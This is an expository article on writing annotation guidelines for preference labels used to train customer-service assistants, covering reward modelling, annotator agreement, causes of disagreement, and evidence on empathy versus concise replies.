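# Writing annotation guidelines for customer-service responses when helpfulness, empathy and conciseness conflict

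## Preference labels for a customer-service assistant

Many companies answer customers with a language model, and they train that model partly on people's judgments of its responses. A person, called an annotator, reads a customer's message and two responses and marks which response is better. That mark is a preference label, and the two responses and the label make a preference pair. Annotators work from a guideline, a document that sets out what to judge, by which criteria, and what to do when the criteria conflict. In some projects, a second language model replaces the annotator and works from a similar document.

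Developers rely on preference judgments because there is no single right reply to an upset customer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. People can also tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

Annotators judge a customer-service reply on whether it solves the problem (helpfulness), shows some regard for how the customer feels (empathy), and avoids wasting the customer's time (conciseness). The label is easy when one reply is best on all three, but the annotator still has to pick one when different replies are best on different dimensions.

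### Three replies to one complaint

A customer writes to an online shop that an order, a child's birthday present, has gone missing for the second time. The shop's policy allows a free replacement or a refund. The assistant writes three candidate replies.

Reply A takes 25 words:

> You can have a free replacement or a refund for the missing order. Tell us which you prefer and we will arrange it.

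It is correct and it offers both remedies. It contains nothing about the customer's feelings.

Reply B takes 109 words:

> I am so sorry to hear that your order has gone missing again. I can only imagine how upsetting this must be, especially when it was a birthday present for your child. Birthdays matter so much to children, and you should not have to worry about a parcel at a time like this. You have every right to feel let down after this has happened twice, and I want you to know that we take it very seriously. To put things right, you can have either a free replacement or a refund for the missing order. Please tell us which one you would prefer and we will arrange it.

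All the practical information in reply A is here too, after 78 words of sympathy.

Reply C takes 35 words:

> I'm sorry this has happened twice, which must be upsetting when it's a birthday present. We can send you a free replacement for the missing order once you reply to confirm.

Nothing in reply C is false, but a customer who reads it will not learn that a refund is available.

### From one label to a trained assistant

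*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how to train a model on annotators' judgements that one reply is better than another. Later projects have kept the main stages of this process. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The team then split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. Each pair enters the dataset as a conversation, a preferred response and a rejected response.

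The second stage produces a reward model, which is a language model with its final, word-predicting layer removed so that it outputs a single number for a conversation and response. Training adjusts the model until the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher number.

In the last stage, the assistant writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, while a penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from the model it started as. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts and ran this last stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The annotator who chose reply A therefore never sees what the assistant tells a customer with a broken kettle. The annotator's label affects that reply only through what the reward model learned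 from it and thousands of others. Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and themselves; for a shop, that group includes whoever wrote the guideline.

Recent projects collect more than a choice between two responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of over 40,000 response pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Each annotator either chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, or rejected both responses, and then wrote a sentence or two of justification. The team kept the three closest grades for each pair and averaged them, discarding the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data but were not used to train reward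 models. This happens, for example, when two annotators slightly prefer response B and one slightly prefers response A. Responses that differ in manner but agree in substance seem especially likely to average close to zero, so a project can pay for labels on its hardest cases and then train on few of them.

Some customer-service teams replace human preference labels with a language model's grades. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant at ByteDance with a language model as the judge. The judge gave separate grades for dialogue quality, which included empathy, intent recognition and naturalness, and for policy compliance and the use of software tools. The reward also included a penalty for replies over a reference length, which grew as they got longer. In live tests against the existing system, the share of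 sessions that users marked as resolved rose by an average of 23.67%, and the share that went to human staff fell by 6.6%. The tests compared whole systems, so they don't show how much the empathy or length terms contributed. Even without human preference pairs, the team had to define in writing what counts as good service and when a reply is too long.

### One score for every quality

To get from labels to scores, most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes it as the basis of the most common training objective. If r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, then

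P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 0 would give 50%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats reward-model training as logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in reward.

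The gap can also be calculated from the labels. If seven of ten annotators prefer reply A, the gap that fits their labels is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85. If they split five to five, the gap is zero, whether all ten found the replies equally good and picked at random or five firmly wanted brevity and five firmly wanted warmth. These two cases cannot be distinguished using only the votes on that pair.

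The annotator has to fit everything they weighed into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the influences on it, along with the annotator's culture and the interface. The written justifications that Wang and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how often some of these factors come up. About half contained words related to correctness, about half contained words related to clarity and coherence, and 31% contained words related to length or detail. The team did not search for words related to empathy, but that omission matters less in a general-purpose dataset than it would in a shop's.

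*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the training objective of a Bradley-Terry reward model uses only the verdict, with no record of which dimensions decided it or how much each one counted. The label "A over B" could come from an annotator who likes short replies, or from one who finds long sympathy insincere and would have marked down even a brief expression of it. The reward model can learn the difference only from patterns across similar pairs, and those patterns are clear only if annotators judged the pairs by similar standards.

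### Measuring agreement

The usual check on whether annotators share a standard is to give two of them the same pairs and count how often their labels match. Some matches will be luck, since two people who toss coins agree about half the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa equals 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. With chance agreement at 50%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

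The same arithmetic applies to preference pairs if each reply is equally likely to win. Two annotators labelling at random would disagree on 50 of every 100 pairs. A kappa of 0.7 means that they disagree on 15, and a kappa of 0.3 means that they disagree on 35, so at 0.3 a second annotator would reverse about a third of the labels. The contractors that Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed 72.6% of the time, which is a kappa of roughly 0.45 under the same assumption about chance.

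On the customary verbal scale, 0.3 counts as "fair" and 0.7 as "substantial". McHugh, writing for health researchers in 2012, considers that scale too generous and regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate. McHugh argues that when two raters disagree, at most one of them can be right, so disagreement measures error in the data. This is only partly true for preference labels. An annotator who fails to notice the missing refund in reply C has made an error, but two annotators who disagree about replies A and B may both have read carefully and weighed brevity against warmth differently. High agreement doesn't rule out error either, because two annotators can both fail to notice that the refund is missing.

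Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs. If both annotators pick the reply on the left 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. McHugh advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa, which is sensible here too.

### Which reply is better?

Now give an annotator the three replies and a guideline that asks only for the better one.

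There are good reasons to prefer Reply A. The customer has already been through this once and needs the problem solved. Reply A's first sentence offers both remedies, and the customer can start either one with a one-word answer. The reply doesn't delay the customer or require them to take anything on trust.

An annotator could just as reasonably choose reply B. The customer didn't need to mention the birthday to make a claim, and presumably mentioned it because it mattered. Reply B addresses the birthday and still offers everything the policy allows. It takes less than half a minute longer to read, which may be justified when the shop has now failed the same customer twice.

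Reply C addresses the parent's upset in one sentence and offers a remedy in the next. The remedy is probably the one a parent wants, since a refund would not get the child a present. The reply's weakness is that it doesn't offer a refund. After two lost parcels, this parent may no longer trust the shop to deliver and may want the money back to buy the present elsewhere.

One annotator can accept all three arguments, depending on which replies are on the screen. Comparing A with B, the annotator notices the difference in length and prefers A. Comparing B with C, they notice the missing refund and prefer B. Comparing C with A, they see practical offers that look much alike at a glance, notice A's coldness and prefer C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) identifies such cycles as violating the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions and traces them to different attributes dominating different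 comparisons. No three scores can satisfy r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A at once. The best fit to those three labels alone gives all the replies equal scores, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance of either reply being preferred in each pair, even though the annotator had a definite preference every time.

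## Why annotators disagree about which response is better

Annotators can disagree about two replies for four reasons. They may interpret the guideline differently, or interpret it the same way but give different weight to helpfulness, empathy and conciseness. Some may have no settled preference, and some may make mistakes. The votes can look the same in all four cases, but improving the guideline reduces only some of these causes and has little effect on the others.

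### Four causes in three replies

A guideline that asks only for the "more helpful" reply leaves annotators to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to another. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training an assistant on preference labels.) Between replies A and C, an annotator looking for information picks A because it offers a refund as well as a replacement, while one looking for support picks C because it apologises. Both have judged the replies correctly, but by different meanings of "helpful". Most of the disagreement would probably go away if the guideline specified which meaning to use.

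A definition helps less with replies A and B, because two annotators may agree that B is warmer and A is shorter but still weigh warmth against brevity differently. They will keep disagreeing until the guideline specifies which quality takes priority.

Another annotator has no firm preference between A and B, so their choice depends on what they have just read. They welcome A's brevity after an hour of rambling replies, but prefer B's warmth if those replies were curt. Their label therefore doesn't reliably predict what they would choose tomorrow.

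Mistakes are most likely with B and C, where a hurried annotator may overlook the missing refund. Annotators would probably change their label at once if someone pointed it out. A guideline can help by listing the remedies a complete reply must offer, but it can't ensure that tired annotators read carefully.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, distinguishes systematic causes from random ones. If annotators waver or slip at random, collecting more labels per pair will tend to cancel out the errors. But if half the annotators want brevity and half want warmth, a hundred of them will still split evenly. Mistakes can be systematic too, and adding annotators doesn't help if most of them overlook the same thing.

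### What annotators disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual annotators' labels in two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose a response or a tie, and if they chose a response, they said whether it was significantly or slightly better. In HelpSteer2, which had about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the team treated the higher-scoring response as the preferred one.

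The team counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This measure penalises a large difference more than a small one, so it doesn't convert neatly into a share of reversed labels.

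To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
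| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| Claims about what the model can do | 4% | 4% |

The samples were small, so a gap of a few points between the datasets means little. The researchers also agreed only moderately about which causes applied, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Still, verbosity was the most common cause in both datasets by a clear margin. Errors were much less common, which counts against McHugh's assumption that disagreement measures error. Even in the cases counted as errors, some annotators may have seen the error and thought it unimportant.

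These were general requests to an assistant, not customer-service conversations. In one verbosity example, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers run to 356 and 53 words. Annotators will surely disagree about length in a shop's data too, though probably less often about refusals. Empathy is not among the ten causes, but annotators have little reason to disagree about it when the question is about necklaces.

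Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's scores distinguish pairs that annotators disagree on from pairs they agree on. They trained Bradley-Terry models and tested them on 500 pairs not used in training. For MultiPref pairs on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice, a model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher a 79% chance of winning, on average. For pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was still 66%. On diverging pairs, the model favoured one response about as strongly as it did when annotators agreed. Training on every individual label made the model less confident overall, but it still failed to separate diverging pairs from agreed ones. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each response was better at identifying disagreement. A project that uses a Bradley-Terry model has to find its contested pairs before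 training, because it can't identify them from the model's scores afterwards.

### Tastes in length

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreements over verbosity to personal taste, and a larger study supports this. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed about 128,000 votes from Arena, a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. For a user with average tastes, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time, but they estimate that 9% of users prefer the shorter response. Length also matters more for some requests than for others.

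Their method treats every vote as if it came from a different person, so some of the apparent variety among users may come from the same people wanting different things on different days. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) could check this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* because they used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people each rated chatbot responses in several conversations. They found that people differed consistently in how much weight they gave certain features, especially length.

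Chen and colleagues also compared these weights with what people said they wanted. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation. The priorities participants had stated in advance, such as how much factuality or helpfulness mattered to them, did not predict the weight they gave to length. Annotators' comments on particular replies are therefore a better guide to how they will label long replies than a questionnaire about their values.

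### Broad words and personal thresholds

How much annotators agree about empathy depends heavily on which component of it they judge. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* examined how well experts agree on six components.

In that 2026 paper, one pair of experts reached a kappa of 0.82 on whether a reply was self-oriented, meaning it focused on the responder, but only 0.25 on whether it validated the other person's emotions. Reply B tells the parent they have every right to feel let down. One expert might count that as validation, and another might dismiss it as a line that would fit any complaint.

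Training reduces disagreement somewhat. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that experts judged empathic replies more consistently than crowd workers did. But a kappa of 0.25 between two experts suggests that expertise can't make up for a vague criterion.

Annotators may disagree about how concise a reply should be. They can all see that reply C is shorter than reply B, but they may differ on whether C is short enough or A is too short. *LoCar* (2026), which evaluates voice assistants in cars, reports lower agreement on conciseness than on the correct use of honorifics or the handling of harmful questions. The likely reason it gives is that annotators have different personal thresholds for how much information a brief reply should contain.

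### Answers without a settled preference

Annotators also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had originally rated one response "much better" and fell to 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better". Xu and Jurgens cite a similar result, in which annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks.

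Two annotators who held exactly the same standard but applied it this inconsistently would agree about 68% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of only 0.36, so a low kappa doesn't prove that annotators hold different standards.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotation responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one.
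- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the response.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator really values, though it may not be fully formed.

Researchers searched the PRISM dataset for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and classified 57% as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this second case a constructed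 preference, because the answer could seem balanced one day and evasive the next.

The percentages cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are meaningless. Constructed preferences are the most relevant to customer service. An annotator may find Reply B caring or long-winded, depending on what they have just read.

Inconsistent annotators can also push labels in one direction. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were on a 100-point scale. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of requests. Part of this may be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open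 whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model. A service team that plans to drop its less consistent annotators should first check whether they favor longer or warmer replies, because dropping them could change the assistant's style.

Giving annotators the same items again can show whether each person judges consistently, but not whether they all interpret the criteria the same way. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answer every time. To detect differences in interpretation, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, or using statistical tests to compare how different groups respond to the same items.

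### Discretion when principles conflict

Even annotators who read every word alike need their own judgment when two instructions favour different replies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this to the discretion of a judge and propose a way to measure it. They take a list of principles and ask, for each one separately, which of two responses follows it better. There are three possible results:

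- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

A shop might have three principles: offer every remedy, acknowledge the customer's feelings, and waste no words. These principles conflict on every pairing of replies A, B and C. A is shorter than B but less warm, A is more complete than C but less warm, and B is more complete than C but longer. There is a consensus for A over a cold, 40-word reply that offers only a replacement, because A is more complete and shorter, and neither reply acknowledges the customer's feelings.

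Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if the annotator goes against a consensus. To measure each principle's priority, they count how often the annotator sides with it when it conflicts with each of the others. They then give every principle a weight w so that sigmoid(w_1 − w_2) is as close as possible to the share of conflicts between principles 1 and 2 in which the annotator sides with principle 1. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, applied to principles instead of replies.

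They applied these measures to two datasets of safety preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They used 21 principles, with GPT-4o as the judge for each.

| | Anthropic | Peking University |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% of pairs | 39.1% of pairs |
| Conflict | 16.3% of pairs | 13.5% of pairs |
| Indifference | 33.0% of pairs | 47.4% of pairs |
| Human choices against a consensus | 28.9% | 14.4% |

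In the Anthropic data, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came last. That order suits a dataset about avoiding harm, but neither dataset came with a complete list of principles, so the team had to infer the ranking from the annotators' choices. Reward models the team trained on the labels ranked most pairs of principles in the same order as the annotators did, so an unwritten ranking can pass from annotators into training without anyone approving it.

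The figures for arbitrary choices need some caution because, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, it can take discretion to decide whether a response follows even one principle. Some of the 28.9% may come from annotators who understood a principle differently from GPT-4o, or who cared about something that wasn't on the list. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus came from its own judgments.

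The high rates of indifference show that a long list of principles can still leave annotators without guidance. More principles would help with those pairs but, as Buyl and colleagues note, would probably also create more conflicts. A service guideline therefore needs tradeoff rules as well as a list of principles. It may need those rules more often than these safety datasets would, because adding sympathy nearly always makes a response longer.

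### Recording opinions or enforcing a standard

Whether a guideline should try to remove disagreement depends on what the labels are for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, a 2021 paper on natural language processing (NLP), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views and the project keeps the differences. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the guideline's view even if they disagree with it. Röttger and colleagues argue that a project should choose one approach deliberately, because otherwise the labels will neither properly represent annotators' opinions nor consistently follow a policy.

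They illustrated the difference with 60 annotators, who marked 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group of 20 answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
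|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did no better than asking for personal opinions, so a guideline that defines empathy in only one line may not help either. The experiment used yes-or-no labels for hate speech, so a service team shouldn't expect the same 0.78 when annotators compare replies.

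For the shop, detailed guidelines should help most when annotators interpret a word differently. They can also settle differences in how annotators weigh the qualities of a reply. An annotator who prefers reply A can still label B or C as better if the rule requires it. Guidelines also give undecided annotators a basis for choosing, although a tie may be the right label when two replies barely differ. Careless mistakes are harder to prevent, and long guidelines may cause more of them, since Röttger and colleagues warn that annotators need training and time to apply such guidelines. Some hard cases will remain. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that revised its guidelines after a pilot of about 50 samples, but its annotators still disagreed about particular boundary cases.

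A strict guideline can hide real differences among customers. If some customers would much rather receive reply A, but the rule tells every annotator to prefer C, the labels will be unanimous and won't show that those customers exist. Annotators also may not know how customers feel. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations reported their own emotions, and outside annotators labelled the same conversations. The two sets of labels agreed poorly, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.21.

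The argument for strict guidelines is that a company needs one service standard. Two customers with the same complaint should hear about the same remedies and get the same basic courtesy. If annotators followed their own tastes, the labels would represent whoever happened to do the labelling, not the customers. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion properly takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, recruited from the right population. Few preference datasets come close to that.

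In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that the company should decide on style. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Coyne favours the first role for questions of tone, because no objective fact settles them and a company has a legitimate interest in how its system speaks to people, but notes that annotators may know things about customers' preferences that the designers don't. The instructions have to make clear which role the company has chosen. Otherwise some annotators will guess at company policy while others report their own taste, and Coyne suspects that this confusion explains part of the low agreement among annotators in the field.

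For training labels, the case for one standard is stronger. The worry about hidden differences applies more to how the company chooses that standard. The company can ask a sample of customers which replies they prefer, record their disagreements, and use both to write the rules that annotators apply.

A single standard can also allow different styles. A rule can ask for more warmth when a customer mentions a child's birthday and less when the whole message is "Order missing, refund please." Tailoring replies to each person's tastes is harder. In simulations by Fradkin and colleagues, where users' tastes were fully known, a system that used both the request and the user's tastes beat the single best model 65% of the time, compared with 54% for a system that used only the request. But Chen and colleagues had a median of six real conversations per person, and personal information improved their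 predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. A shop that hears from most customers once or twice a year will usually learn more from the message itself than from the customer's history.

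## What customers gain from empathy and from short answers

A company that wants one service standard has to decide whether the standard is mainly meant to make customers feel that someone cares, leave them satisfied with the service, or solve their problem, because few replies do all three equally well. The parent whose birthday parcel went missing may find reply B the warmest, but its 78 words of sympathy do no more than reply A to get the present delivered. Reply C may leave the same parent satisfied only because they don't know they could have had a refund.

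A survey can measure how warm customers found a response and how satisfied they were, but to find out whether the problem was solved, someone has to check what happened afterward, such as whether a parcel arrived.

### Experiments in customer service

Service researchers haven't settled whether empathetic chatbots improve results for customers. *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) describes recent findings as mixed and says managers are unsure what such chatbots add.

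This may be partly because warmth and competence are separate impressions. *Seeking empathy or suggesting a solution?* reports three experiments comparing two kinds of message a chatbot could send after failing a customer, one suggesting a solution and the other seeking the customer's empathy. Both had a positive effect, but the solution made the chatbot seem more competent and the appeal for empathy made it seem warmer. Customers' preference depended on whom they blamed for the failure and how often it had happened. Annotators who judged these messages on warmth alone would probably prefer a different one from annotators who judged them on competence. The experiments don't show how customers would react to reply B, which offers sympathy instead of asking for it.

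Customers also react to who responds to a service failure. In three experiments, Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found that customers were less satisfied, and saw the company as less focused on them, when a voice assistant responded. Those impressions affected loyalty and plans to buy again. An apology that works well from a human employee may therefore be less effective from software, so a guideline writer shouldn't copy the rules unchanged from a training manual for human staff.

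These experiments measured impressions and intentions. Gao and colleagues did count resolved sessions, but they didn't test warmth separately.

### How customers sound and how they rate the service

Few customers fill in surveys, but nearly all write messages, so many companies use sentiment analysis to estimate how satisfied their customers are. In sentiment analysis, software classifies the tone of a text as positive, neutral or negative.

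Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, tested this on 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. For each conversation, Potteiger used separate GPT-5.4 prompts to identify the customer's tone, estimate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and determine whether they had reported a specific problem. Potteiger then compared the results with customers' own ratings, which existed for 3,911 conversations.

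| | Customer's tone | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the customer's rating | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Share of low ratings (1 to 3) it caught | 30% | 31% |
| Share of its warnings that were right | 29% | 51% |

Only 355 of the ratings were low. By these percentages, a negative tone identified about 107 of those unhappy customers, but also wrongly flagged roughly 260 who later rated the service 4 or 5. Estimated satisfaction wrongly flagged fewer than half as many, but both measures missed more than two-thirds of the unhappy customers.

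Some of those customers were just being polite. One wrote in about a donation that had been charged twice, kept a neutral tone, and then gave the lowest rating with the comment "A definite run around." GPT-5.4 had estimated this customer's satisfaction at 4. Other customers reported a problem and were happy anyway. Among customers the model classified as satisfied, the average rating was 4.65 for those who had reported a problem and 4.57 for those who hadn't.

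Potteiger found that tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of conversations. Most of this disagreement is unsurprising, because about four-fifths of the cases were customers with a neutral tone and an estimated satisfaction of 4 or 5, and satisfied customers have no particular reason to sound delighted. Both readings also came from the same model. The comparison with customers' own ratings is better evidence, but only 5.55% of conversations had a rating, and the customers who left one were somewhat more positive than the rest. The data come from one platform, and Potteiger's employer, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis. Even so, a correlation of 0.36 is too weak to justify judging a reply by the customer's tone.

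### Preferences from the customer's next message

A company might try to do without annotators by watching how customers react. If a customer sounds happier after a reply, the reply was presumably good. Lee and Han (2025), in *Sentimatic*, built a method on this idea and used it to produce 1,174 preference pairs without human labels.

They started with real Twitter conversations between companies and dissatisfied customers, and cut each one down to the customer's first message, the agent's reply and the customer's next message. The method then has four steps:

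1. Three language models score the sentiment of both customer messages. The method averages their scores and subtracts the first message's score from the second's.
2. Replies followed by a rise in sentiment go into a positive set, and replies followed by a fall go into a negative set. The training data had 1,530 positive and 1,129 negative replies.
3. One model learns to write replies like those in the positive set, and another learns from the negative set. Both then write several replies to each of 357 new customer messages, which gives pairs of replies to the same message.
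4. A similarity measure called BERTScore compares the new replies with what the human agent actually wrote. The method discards replies that stray too far from the original, and labels the positive model's reply as the preferred one.

The third step solves a problem with the original data, in which each customer received only one reply, so there was nothing to compare it with.

Lee and Han used the pairs to train a small language model and compared it with a version trained only to imitate human agents. Three language models judged the results. The table shows how often each judge preferred each version; the rest were ties.

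| Judge | Handling negative emotions: Sentimatic / imitation | Problem-solving: Sentimatic / imitation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% / 15% | 48% / 9% |
| ChatGPT | 64% / 19% | 63% / 18% |
| GPT-o3 | 82% / 13% | 47% / 47% |

The judge that recorded the largest improvement in handling emotions recorded none in problem-solving. No customer or human annotator rated the replies, and the published examples are weak. When one customer told Spotify which function had stopped working, on what device and in which software version, the Sentimatic model generated a request for more information about the problem. When another wrote furiously that a phone company had caused weeks of pain, the model generated a reply thanking them for getting back in touch and saying it had passed their feedback to the developers. That reply contains no apology or remedy, though Lee and Han describe it as calm, professional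 and empathetic.

Potteiger's results cast doubt on the method but don't refute it, because Potteiger measured a customer's tone over a whole conversation, while Lee and Han measure how it changes. Measuring the change partly accounts for customers who always write bluntly, but a change in tone also has problems as a label.

The customer's next message comes too early to show whether the agent solved the problem. A customer may calm down when an agent promises to look into the matter, long before anyone has done so. Very angry customers also have more room to calm down than to get angrier, so their next message will tend to be milder whatever the agent wrote. And if a reply answers the question completely, the customer may never write again, so a method that relies on the next message would leave out some of the best replies.

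The method can also overrate replies that leave out information. Suppose the parent receives reply C and answers, "Thank you, please send it." The parent sounds happier, so reply C counts as good, although it never mentioned the refund. The method can also underrate honest refusals. A customer who asks for something the policy doesn't allow will probably sound less happy after a clear and correct no than after a vague promise to check, so an assistant trained on these labels could learn to be vague.

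A shop can still use a sudden drop in sentiment to find conversations worth annotating. Annotators should then judge the reply by the guideline, whatever the customer's mood.

### Empathy as a fitting answer

Users often mean more than sympathy when they call a reply empathetic. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) asked 109 employees of a large technology company to use a chatbot for about four weeks whenever they needed help. The employees had 695 conversations, on subjects ranging from writing tasks to trouble with a friend or a boss. They rated the chatbot's replies for empathy overall and on seven dimensions, including whether it understood their feelings, whether it understood their aims, and whether its response was appropriate.

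Participants ranked understanding their aims as the most important dimension, followed by an appropriate response and then understanding their feelings. One explained that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". Another had expected empathy to mean phrases like "I am so sorry", but after using the chatbot wanted subtler responses that were adapted to the situation and asked questions, acknowledged feelings or gave advice at the right moments.

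The same participant had told the chatbot about struggling to make progress on several projects, and received seven suggestions. When the participant called this overwhelming, the chatbot apologised but repeated the mistake by offering three more. The participant rated that reply "Poor" and called its empathy superficial.

Practical help could also come too soon. A participant who wrote about the harm done by a difficult boss rated a reply that went straight to solutions "Very poor". Another, who was anxious, liked a reply that acknowledged the anxiety in one sentence and then gave practical advice, the same structure as Reply C.

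In the same study, Suh and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four chatbots. Two of them used GPT-4, and one of these had extra instructions to be empathetic. Participants rated its empathy 0.35 points higher than the other's on a five-point scale. So instructions can make a chatbot seem more empathetic, but this comparison doesn't show that users got better help.

Participants' ratings of empathy correlated at 0.62 with whether they felt they had completed their task. This is hard to interpret, because ratings on the seven dimensions rose and fell together so closely that they may largely reflect a single overall impression. A user who got a good answer may rate everything about the chatbot highly, including its empathy. An annotator could likewise credit reply A with warmth because it solves the problem.

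### When sympathy is unwelcome

Participants in Suh and colleagues' study considered empathy relevant to only 46% of the chatbot's replies. Before each conversation, they chose how much empathy they wanted, from 1 (minimal) to 3 (high). Compared with information tasks, they asked for about 0.7 points more for personal issues and about 0.4 points more for problems at work.

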